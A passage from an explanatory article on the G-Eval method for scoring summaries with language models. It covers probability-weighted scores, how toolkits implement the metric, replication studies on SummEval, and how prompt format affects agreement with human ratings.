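Their solution uses the probabilities behind the digit. If the allowed scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> and the model gives score *s*<sub>i</sub> the probability *p*(*s*<sub>i</sub>), then

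$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here are two invented summaries for which the likeliest score is 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Second summary | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.62 |

For the first summary, the sum is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 3.10. Using only the most likely digit, both summaries would get a 3. Their weighted scores differ because the second most likely score was 4 for the first summary and 2 for the second.

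The paper's own example is similar. The article is about the former footballer Paul Merson criticising Andros Townsend, who had come on as a substitute with seven minutes left. In the summary, Merson comes on instead. The summary's most likely coherence score is 3, and its weighted score is 2.59.

The weighted average breaks ties, but it does much less to spread out clustered scores. If the model gives one summary a 98% chance of a 3 and a 2% chance of a 4, and another a 98% chance of a 3 and a 2% chance of a 2, the weighted scores are 3.02 and 2.98. That difference is enough to rank the summaries and can raise rank correlations, but the ranking depends on very small probabilities. The average also hides how spread out the probabilities are. A summary with even odds of a 1 or a 5 gets 3.00, the same as one that is certain to get a 3.

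The formula assumes that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1, but a model may also assign some probability to other tokens, such as a word that opens a sentence. Suppose these tokens take up 10% of the probability for the first summary, and the five scores share the rest in the same proportions as before. The plain sum drops from 3.10 to 2.79. Dividing it by 0.9, the total probability of the valid scores, brings it back to 3.10.

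### Twenty samples in place of probabilities

When Liu and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities for GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) but not for GPT-4. For GPT-4, they requested 20 replies to each prompt and used the share of replies with each score as an estimate of its probability. Weighting the scores by these estimates gives the same result as averaging the 20 scores.

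The 20 samples reflect the model's probabilities because temperature and "top p" are both set to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token in proportion to its probability, whereas at 0 it would return the same digit nearly every time. A top p of 1 keeps unlikely tokens in the draw, so an occasional 1 or 5 can still appear.

If the 20 replies for the first summary matched its probabilities exactly, there would be one 1, three 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and one 5, for an average of 3.10. A real draw will usually differ. With no 1s, two 2s, ten 3s, seven 4s and one 5, the average is 3.35. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

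$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p(s_i)\,(s_i - \text{score})^2}{20}}$$

For the first summary this is √(0.79/20) = 0.20, and for the second √(0.72/20) = 0.19. Their true scores are 0.48 apart, so the estimates put the first summary ahead about 19 times in 20. Two summaries with the same spread but true scores only 0.1 apart would be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many replies, or 80 per summary.

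Sampling is least useful when the model gives the same digit almost every time. In the example with scores of 3.02 and 2.98, there is a 45% chance that all 40 replies are 3s, which restores the tie the method was meant to break. Using the model's probabilities directly avoids this problem.

### Which models still return probabilities?

Computing the weighted score directly requires the probabilities of both the chosen digit and the alternatives. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can read these. Whether a closed model's API returns them depends on the provider, and at OpenAI mainly on whether the model reasons before it answers.

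Reasoning models write hidden notes before the visible reply, and the "reasoning effort" setting controls how much they write. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 returns log probabilities only when this setting is "none", the default, and requesting them at any other setting produces an error. Requesting them from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano always produces an error.

The newer generation follows the same rule, but reasoning can't be turned off in some of its models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting for reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the original formula can't run on them. A developer who wants G-Eval's weighted score from this family has to use one of the first three models with reasoning turned off.

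Even where OpenAI allows log probabilities, they haven't always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned up to five. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. G-Eval needs the probabilities of the other scores too, because knowing that a 3 has a 50% chance doesn't show whether the remaining 50% is on higher or lower scores.

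A second forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty log probabilities whenever the reply had to follow a fixed JSON format, which evaluation software often requires so that it can read the score. *Get logprobs at output token level*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash also rejected a request for log probabilities.

Sampling is still possible with a reasoning model, but OpenAI doesn't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on, so the developer cannot control how much the replies vary. Each of the 20 replies follows its own hidden notes, so their average now reflects variation in the reasoning as well as in the final digit. Because the model writes these notes about the particular summary before scoring it, using G-Eval's original prompt with a reasoning model is no longer G-Eval as published, even though the form still allows only a score.

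Nobody can settle such differences by running the original model again through OpenAI. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists GPT-4's shutdown date as 23 October 2026.

### What current toolkits call "G-Eval"

Several software packages for testing AI applications include a metric named G-Eval. These versions keep the written criterion and the list of steps but change much of the rest of the original method.

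DeepEval, an open-source package from Confident AI, runs more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day, according to its documentation. The metric uses GPT-5.4 by default and returns a score between 0 and 1 with a written reason. Developers supply either a criterion or their own steps. If they supply only a criterion, the model drafts new steps on every run, which the documentation lists as the usual cause of inconsistent scores. The original method avoids this by keeping one list of steps per criterion. Vongthongsri's *G-Eval Simply Explained*, a Confident AI guide, recommends fixing the steps once the criterion has settled, which also lets a developer reword a step that gives bad ratings. The coverage check in the coherence prompt would be a good candidate for rewording.

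DeepEval also averages over token probabilities, which Confident AI described in early 2025 as automatic except with custom models. The clustering that Liu and colleagues wanted to fix evidently persists, because DeepEval's documentation has an entry on how to stop scores from bunching in the middle. It recommends describing what each band of a 0-to-10 scale means, or switching to a strict mode that returns only 0 or 1. Strict mode loses the fine grading that the weighted average was supposed to provide.

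Opik, a toolkit from the company Comet, has the model build the steps once and reuse them, as in the paper. The model then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which Opik divides by 10. An earlier version of Opik's instructions ended with "NO TEXT, ONLY SCORE", much like the original form, but the current technical reference, Comet's *GEval*, describes a score with a rationale. Opik requests the 20 most likely tokens and averages over the valid scores. But OpenAI rejects such requests for some models, including Opik's default, GPT-5 nano, so a user who keeps the defaults gets G-Eval's steps without its scoring formula. Opik's documentation warns that newer models may not expose log probabilities and that scores can change from one model to another.

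Promptfoo calls the model once to write the evaluation steps and again to score the output, using GPT-4.1 by default. Its documentation describes a score from 0 to 1 and doesn't mention averaging over probabilities. In a sample reply from a copy of promptfoo's test code on DagsHub, the score comes before the reason, so the reason justifies a number the model has already given.

Kiln, another open-source package, departs from the paper in the opposite direction. It has the model reason through each output, following steps that the developer supplies, before giving its ratings. The program finds the rating in the reply, reads the ten likeliest tokens at that position, discards those that aren't valid scores and averages the rest, weighted by their normalised probabilities. It stops with an error if the model returns no probabilities. This follows the paper's formula, but the weighting may make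 less difference. Once the model has written that a summary deserves a 4, it is almost certain to give a 4 as its rating, so the weighted score will probably be close to a whole number again.

| | Who writes the steps | What the model writes about each text | Average over possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2023) | Model, once per criterion | Score only | Yes, from probabilities or 20 samples |
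| DeepEval | Developer, or model on each run | Score and reason | Yes, from probabilities |
| Opik | Model, once per metric | Score and reason | Only if the model returns probabilities |
| promptfoo | Model | Score, then reason | None described |
| Kiln | Developer | Reasoning, then score | Yes, or an error |

Other versions differ in smaller ways. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts with G-Eval* describes a version with more general prompts and a new way to read the score from the reply. Microsoft checked this version against SummEval. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighted average as an optional step.

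In G-Eval's coherence prompt, the evaluation steps are only instructions, and the model gives one score from 1 to 5 for the whole criterion. Vongthongsri wrongly writes that the original method had the model answer yes, no or unsure to each step and then combined the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The meaning of "form-filling" has also changed. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that the model fills in a blank with a score, while DeepEval's documentation uses it to mean choosing which texts go into the prompt.

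That choice can make G-Eval a reference-based metric. Liu and colleagues designed it to work without references, but its most common use in DeepEval is "answer correctness", which usually compares an output with an expected answer that the developer supplies. The correlations from the 2023 paper don't apply to scores produced this way.

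## Did G-Eval beat the older metrics, and do others get the same result?

In 2023, G-Eval's scores with GPT-4 correlated with SummEval's expert ratings far more strongly than ROUGE or BERTScore did, and slightly more strongly than UniEval, the best trained metric. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval. Researchers who later ran the same prompts on other models mostly got similar correlations, but an attempt to recompute the original figures from the released data failed.

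### The 2023 results on SummEval

Liu and colleagues used summary-level Spearman correlations, which compare how a metric and the experts rank the 16 summaries of each article.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
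| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

G-Eval outperforms the reference-based metrics by a wide margin on every dimension. Those metrics do best on relevance, probably because a summary that picks the same facts as the reference tends to repeat the reference's words. Shared words are a much weaker sign of whether the sentences are grammatical or follow from one another.

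If ties are ignored, the paper's Kendall correlations show how many of an article's 120 pairs of summaries each metric ranks in the same order as the experts. ROUGE-1, with an average correlation of 0.150, matches the experts on about 69 pairs, UniEval on about 83, and G-Eval with GPT-4 on about 85. Guessing would match them on about 60.

The abstract describes G-Eval as beating all previous methods "by a large margin". That is a fair description of its lead over ROUGE but a generous one of its lead over UniEval, which averages 0.040. Most of the lead over UniEval comes from relevance, where G-Eval with GPT-4 is ahead by 0.121, and most of the rest comes from consistency, where it is ahead by 0.061. The gaps on coherence and fluency are each less than 0.01. The paper's results table has no confidence intervals, and gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

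With GPT-3.5, G-Eval loses to UniEval on all four dimensions, even though UniEval runs on the much smaller T5. GPTScore also has a higher average than the GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval, but only because it does better on consistency. It trails on the other three dimensions by about 0.02 at most. These results give little reason to think that asking for a rating works better than computing a likelihood when the underlying model is no stronger. Liu and colleagues credit GPT-4's larger size for the improvement over GPT-3.5, but the two models also differ in their training, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

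### The headline average is slightly wrong

Other papers quote a figure of 0.514 for G-Eval, but the four GPT-4 correlations in the table (0.582, 0.507, 0.455 and 0.547) average 0.523. The reported GPT-3.5 average is also too low, at 0.401 instead of 0.409. The averages for the other metrics match their rows, apart from rounding.

Perhaps someone updated an individual result without recalculating the average, but the paper gives no explanation. The correction raises GPT-4's lead over UniEval from 0.040 to 0.049 and leaves GPT-3.5 behind both UniEval and GPTScore. It also raises the apparent benefit of the evaluation steps from 0.014 to 0.023, because the average without the steps was already correct.

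### Replies in conversations

Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 replies to 60 conversations. People had rated the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation). G-Eval's average Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.575 when it ran on GPT-4 and 0.574 on GPT-3.5, compared with 0.552 for UniEval and 0.243 for ROUGE-L. Liu and colleagues take the near-tie between the two GPT models as a sign that this benchmark is relatively easy.

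G-Eval's lead over UniEval looks much larger in the table's second column, at 0.588 to 0.417. But Chiang and Lee noticed that the caption lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, while the column headings are the symbols for Pearson and Spearman. UniEval's second figure is at least 0.12 below its first on every quality, whereas G-Eval's two figures are nearly equal. Kendall correlations are usually lower than the other two, so the second column may contain Kendall figures for UniEval and Spearman figures for G-Eval, which would make the large lead an artefact of the mismatch.

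The Pearson results are close and mixed. UniEval beats GPT-4 on groundedness, 0.577 to 0.531, and is marginally ahead on coherence.

### The recomputation that failed

Chiang and Lee had too little access to GPT-4 to repeat the experiment. They tried something that should have been easier, which was to take the GPT-4 responses and code that Liu and colleagues had released and recalculate the correlations. The results didn't match the paper. The summary-level Kendall correlations allow a direct comparison:

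| Kendall correlation, GPT-4 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| Recomputed | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |

Coherence and consistency barely change, relevance drops by 0.024, and fluency rises by 0.079. Given this mismatch, a difference of a few hundredths between G-Eval and another metric deserves little trust. The mismatch doesn't suggest that Liu and colleagues exaggerated G-Eval's performance, since the recomputed figures average slightly higher than the published ones.

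The released fluency prompt also used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters used 1 to 5, and its criteria differed considerably from theirs. The released fluency responses came from a prompt without evaluation steps, unlike the responses for the other three dimensions. The recomputed fluency figure should therefore match the paper's result of 0.334 for G-Eval without steps, but it is 0.457, which is also far from the 0.378 published for the full method.

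Changing the scale doesn't necessarily ruin a correlation, but a three-point scale allows fewer distinctions, and a model may use one set of numbers differently from another. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) tested the effect of the numbers alone by having models rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on four five-point scales: 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The Spearman correlation of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was 0.468 on the 1-to-5 scale but 0.313 on the 2-to-6 scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did best on the 3-to-7 scale, with 0.426, compared with 0.309 on the 1-to-5 scale.

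Chiang and Lee found that the mismatched fluency prompt significantly lowered the Pearson correlation when ChatGPT analysed each summary before rating it. They suspect that a model writing an analysis follows the stated criteria more closely, which lowers the correlation when the human raters used different ones. They wrote a new fluency prompt with the original definition and scale, which later researchers have also used.

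They then ran G-Eval on ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo), with evaluation steps and 20 samples per summary. The Kendall correlations were 0.359 for coherence, 0.286 for consistency, 0.203 for fluency and 0.327 for relevance. These average 0.294, which is below the 0.323 average of the published figures for the older GPT-3.5 model and well below UniEval's 0.377. Fluency accounts for the whole shortfall against the older model, which scored 0.347 on fluency, possibly with the flawed prompt.

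Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduced ChatGPT's average Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.29. Adding an opening instruction to behave like a human annotator also reduced it to 0.29. Chiang and Lee used five samples per summary instead of 20 for these tests, but report that this made little difference.

Chiang and Lee's conversation results were closer to the original. ChatGPT's average Pearson correlation on Topical-Chat, calculated within each conversation, was 0.552, compared with the published 0.574 for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues had not released their Topical-Chat prompts, so Chiang and Lee wrote their own from the instructions given to the human raters.

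### The same prompts on other models

The most direct reruns are in *SEEval*, by Wu, Hossain and colleagues at Amazon (2025). They used G-Eval as a baseline for their own method, in which the model first explains the rating task in its own words. They took the released G-Eval prompts for coherence, consistency and relevance, and Chiang and Lee's corrected prompt for fluency. They ran these on two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Command R+ and Mistral Large 2.

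| Metric or backbone model | Score per summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | Probability of "Yes" | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Average of 20 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Average of 20 | 0.526 | 0.470 | 0.463 | 0.477 | 0.484 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single | 0.484 | 0.670 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.536 |
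| Command R+ | Single | 0.506 | 0.612 | 0.468 | 0.431 | 0.505 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Single | 0.593 | 0.429 | 0.520 | 0.538 | 0.520 |

All four models beat UniEval on average, and their averages are within about 0.04 of GPT-4's. The broad 2023 result therefore holds for models from three other companies, with a repaired fluency prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet, the only one scored the same way as GPT-4, beats UniEval by just 0.010.

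Results on the individual dimensions are much less stable. UniEval still beats three of the four newer models on coherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has by far the highest correlation for consistency but is almost 0.10 below GPT-4 on coherence. Mistral Large 2 leads on coherence but falls below UniEval on consistency. A developer who cares about one quality can't assume the model with the best average is the best choice.

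The scoring method also affects the comparison. When Wu and colleagues took a single score from Claude 3 Sonnet instead of averaging 20, the model's correlation for consistency rose from 0.470 to 0.571, while its overall average hardly changed. Ties may explain this, since they are common both in whole-number scores and in the experts' consistency scores. The same effect probably accounts for some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.670. The best comparison for the single-score rows is GPT-4 without the weighted average, which had an overall correlation of 0.502. The three newer models exceed that by 0.003 to 0.034.

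The improvement is clearer on Topical-Chat. With single scores, plain G-Eval had an average Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.683 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.665 on Mistral Large 2 and 0.597 on Command R+, compared with GPT-4's 0.575 in 2023. These runs used Chiang and Lee's prompts, whose wording may account for some of the gain.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, ran plain G-Eval on seven open-weight models and report average Kendall correlations on SummEval:

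| Backbone model | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.442 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.407 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.394 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.392 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.259 |

Five of the seven models beat UniEval's 0.377, but only Gemma 3 27B beats the 0.418 published for GPT-4. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, has the lowest correlation. This rose to 0.461 when Li and Chaturvedi had the model write an analysis before each rating, so it isn't simply a poor judge of summaries. G-Eval's score-only form seems to work badly with some models.

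### Have newer models raised agreement?

Small models have improved a lot, and some now roughly match GPT-4's 2023 result. Among the strongest models, the published gains on SummEval are modest. Most recent studies use their own prompts, so they compare newer models with GPT-4 but don't test G-Eval itself.

In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) had three small models analyse each summary and then rate it. Qwen3-8B reached an average summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.498, compared with 0.385 for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.372 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B has eight billion parameters and fits on a single graphics card, yet it came within 0.02 of the published GPT-4 figure with one score per summary instead of 20.

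Some models are too small to score text well. *SLMJury* (2026) compared 16 small models on SummEval and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.078 for Llama-3.2-3B and −0.013 for Llama-3.2-1B, which is no better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.293, well below the 0.372 that Deng and colleagues report for the same model. Differences in set-up between studies can therefore affect the correlation as much as differences between models.

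Results for larger models vary. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025), the average Kendall correlations were 0.399 for DeepSeek V3, 0.393 for Qwen 2.5 32B, 0.375 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.34 for OpenAI's o3-mini, all below GPT-4's 0.418. Li and Chaturvedi got 0.476 from GPT-5.4 mini, which analysed each summary first, and 0.377 from the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The 0.476 is a small improvement on the Kendall correlation of 0.446 that GPT-4 had in 2023 without the weighted average.

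In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the highest Spearman correlation among these newer models. They tested six models on 700 SummEval summaries from seven systems, and each model rated all four dimensions in one reply.

| Model | Spearman correlation | Typical error in points (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.590 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.540 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.481 | 1.09 |
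| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.449 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.415 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.273 | 0.46 |

The 0.590 isn't directly comparable with 0.514, because leaving out more than half of the systems changes the ranking task. The error column shows how far each model's scores are from the human scores, using root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Qwen3.5-27B ranks summaries best, but its error is higher than that of Gemma 3 4B, which ranks them worst. The average human score was 4.29, so a model that gave nearly every summary a 4 would have a small error even though it barely distinguished better summaries from worse ones.

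The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, collected SummEval ratings from 17 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They then estimated a single underlying quality for each summary with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that corrects for strict and lenient raters:

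$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k+1)}{P(\text{score } k)} = \text{quality} - \text{strictness} - \text{difficulty} - \text{step}_k$$

The left side compares the chance that a rater gives a summary a score of *k* + 1 on one dimension with the chance of a score of *k*. The higher score is more likely when the summary is better, and less likely when the rater is strict or high marks are hard to get on that dimension. The last term allows some steps up the scale, such as from 4 to 5, to be harder than others.

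Cong and colleagues fitted this model separately to the human ratings and the language models' ratings, then correlated the two sets of quality estimates. With all 17 language models and all eight human raters, the Spearman correlation was 0.371. Keeping only the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters raised it to 0.408. Also dropping the five crowd workers, leaving only the three experts, raised it to 0.688. These correlations use pooled ratings from many models across all four dimensions, so they aren't directly comparable with G-Eval's 0.514. Dropping the crowd workers raised the correlation far more than dropping the smaller models did.

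Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, ran G-Eval's SummEval prompts, without the evaluation steps, on some of the strongest models of 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They measured error instead of correlation because software teams usually test a summary against a fixed threshold, such as a coherence score of at least 4. The available results therefore can't show whether these models rank summaries better than GPT-4 did.

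The choice of model still affects the scores themselves. Nguyen and Ghose rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average difference between two models from 1, which gave an agreement of 0.84. On the original five-point scale, two models differed on average by about 0.6 points on the same summary, while repeated runs of the same model differed by only about 0.1 points. If a team sets its threshold with one of these models and then switches to another, summaries could start to pass or fail without any change in their quality.

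## Do step-by-step reasoning and averaged scores bring ratings closer to human ones?

Step-by-step reasoning and averaged scores can both help, but not reliably. On SummEval, G-Eval's evaluation steps and its probability-weighted score each added less than 0.02 to GPT-4's correlation with human ratings. In 2023, asking ChatGPT to write about each summary as well as rate it produced much larger gains. Later tests found small gains, no gains or losses, depending on the model, the quality being rated and the method for turning the reply into a score.

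### G-Eval with parts removed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of G-Eval by removing them one at a time and scoring SummEval again with GPT-4, a kind of experiment called an ablation. They also tried a bare prompt that told GPT-4 to score each dimension from 1 to 5, with no task introduction, criterion or evaluation steps. These are the summary-level Spearman correlations:

| GPT-4 with | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average | Actual mean |
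|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| No evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| No probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Bare prompt | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

These figures come from the conference version of the paper, which reports higher fluency correlations than the preprint (0.506 instead of 0.455 for the full method) but the same overall average. The conference version also removes most of the largest mismatch with Chiang and Lee's recomputation, because its Kendall correlation for fluency is 0.455 and theirs is 0.457.

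Going by the actual means, the steps and the probabilities each add about 0.016. Removing the human-written task introduction and criterion along with the steps lowers the mean by a further 0.055, more than three times as much. The largest part of that drop is on consistency, perhaps because a model given no definition of "consistency" could take it to mean several things.

The weighted score helped GPT-3.5, the weaker model, more than GPT-4. Without it, GPT-3.5's published average fell from 0.401 to 0.346. This may be because GPT-3.5's most likely digit varied less from summary to summary, so the probabilities could add more information. The weighted scores were also computed differently, because Liu and colleagues read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly but had to estimate GPT-4's from 20 samples.

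### Why Kendall's tau rose without the probabilities

Removing the probabilities lowered the average Spearman correlation but raised the average Kendall correlation, from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, because whole-number scores leave many pairs of summaries tied and Kendall's tau-b penalises a tie less than a wrong order.

Suppose human raters give the 16 summaries of an article 16 different scores, so that each of the 120 pairs has a right order. A model that answers in whole numbers ties 54 pairs, orders 53 correctly and gets 13 wrong. Its tau-b is

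$$\frac{53-13}{\sqrt{66 \times 120}} = 0.45$$

Weighting by probability then breaks all 54 ties, 32 of them correctly and 22 incorrectly. That is better than tossing a coin, which would get 27 right, yet the correlation falls:

$$\frac{(53+32)-(13+22)}{120} = 0.42$$

Tau-b would fall unless the weighted scores ordered at least 34 of the 54 tied pairs correctly, or 63%. Kendall's tau can therefore drop even when the scores have become more useful for choosing between two summaries.

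Ties in the human ratings add to the effect. If the experts and the model both tie a pair of summaries, tau-b ignores the pair. Once weighting gives the two summaries slightly different scores, the pair counts against the model. Weighting should therefore do the most harm on the dimensions where the experts tie most often, and the results fit this quite well. The table compares the changes with the human tie ratios that Gao and colleagues reported. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet come from Wu and colleagues, who ran G-Eval on it both with 20 averaged samples and with a single score.

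| | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tie ratio | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Kendall change from averaging, GPT-4 | −0.034 | −0.018 | −0.011 | −0.015 |
| Kendall change from averaging, Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.140 | −0.054 | −0.014 | +0.021 |
| Spearman change from averaging, GPT-4 | +0.006 | +0.001 | +0.036 | +0.022 |
| Spearman change from averaging, Claude 3 Sonnet | −0.101 | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.072 |

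Averaging improves the Spearman correlation for relevance and coherence with both models. It doesn't change the correlation for fluency, and for consistency it either doesn't help or lowers it. When experts give two summaries the same top score, a method that gives one 4.95 and the other 4.90 is mostly ranking noise. Liu and colleagues treat the Spearman gain as evidence that averaging captures subtle differences, which seems right only where human raters see differences too.

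### Evaluation steps on a weaker model

Chiang and Lee noticed that the steps changed many of GPT-4's correlations by less than 0.02. To test whether the difference was real, they compared G-Eval on ChatGPT with and without the steps.

The steps raised the dataset-level Pearson correlation from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance, but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four differences were significant by Williams's test. However, the summary-level Kendall correlation for fluency rose from 0.177 to 0.203 with the steps, so they apparently helped ChatGPT rank the fluency of summaries of one article while making its fluency scores less comparable across articles.

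On Topical-Chat, the set of rated conversation replies, the steps made no significant difference to naturalness, coherence or engagingness. The correlation for groundedness fell from 0.358 to 0.311 when calculated across the whole dataset, but rose from 0.666 to 0.685 when calculated within each conversation.

Chiang and Lee conclude that the steps don't consistently improve results, and suggest this is because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. In G-Eval's coherence prompt, for example, the steps amount to reading the article, reading the summary and giving a score. Still, the steps produced a fairly large increase in ChatGPT's average Kendall correlation, from 0.215 to 0.294, possibly because a weaker model benefits from reading the same instruction twice.

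### Letting the model write more than a number

Chiang and Lee then dropped the steps and changed what ChatGPT could write in its reply. They compared four kinds of prompt:

- *Score only* ends with G-Eval's form, which forbids anything but a number.
- *Free text* asks how coherent (or fluent, and so on) the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5 and doesn't restrict the reply.
- *Rate, then explain* asks for a score followed by reasons.
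- *Analyse, then rate* asks for an analysis of the summary followed by a score.

The table shows dataset-level Pearson correlations for each dimension. The last two columns show the average Pearson correlation and the average summary-level Kendall correlation across the four dimensions.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.294 |
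| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.215 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 | 0.358 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 | 0.356 |

When ChatGPT wrote an analysis before giving its rating, its correlation with human ratings for coherence reached 0.635, above the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from GPT-4's released scores. It remained behind GPT-4 on the other three dimensions. Even the best two prompts had Kendall correlations below UniEval's 0.377, so the extra writing didn't make ChatGPT better than the small trained model at ranking the summaries of one article.

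The gains held up at a sampling temperature of 0.3, which lowered plain G-Eval's correlation by about a quarter. When the prompt asked for an explanation after the score, the average Pearson correlation fell only from 0.498 to 0.485. The drop was larger when the prompt asked for an analysis first, from about 0.52 to 0.45, mostly because of a lower correlation on relevance.

### How can a later explanation change an earlier score?

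The correlation for coherence was 0.557 when the prompt asked for a rating followed by an explanation, and 0.344 when it asked for a rating alone. This rate-then-explain result is odd, since the explanation comes after the score and cannot influence it.

Asking for an explanation can influence the score even when the explanation comes after it, because the model processes the whole prompt before writing the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. A related possibility is that ratings given with reasons in the training text, as in detailed reviews, reflect more careful judgements than ratings given alone, and a prompt that asks for reasons may lead the model to imitate those more careful ratings.

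ChatGPT mostly answered the free-text prompt with a single number, just as it did under the score-only rule. Yet its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.328 to 0.476 for consistency and from 0.361 to 0.477 for fluency. Asking for an explanation after the score added nothing more on these two dimensions, so the whole gain there came from replacing G-Eval's fill-in form with an ordinary question. For coherence and relevance, asking for an explanation added about 0.10 and 0.19 to the correlations.

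Chiang and Lee changed the restriction and the wording of the question at the same time, so their experiment can't show which mattered. But it does show that when a prompt that mentions reasons produces better ratings, that doesn't prove the model reasoned its way to them. On average, the scores ChatGPT gave before writing any reasons ranked summaries as well as those it gave afterwards, with Kendall correlations of 0.358 and 0.356 respectively.

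### Having the model explain the task first

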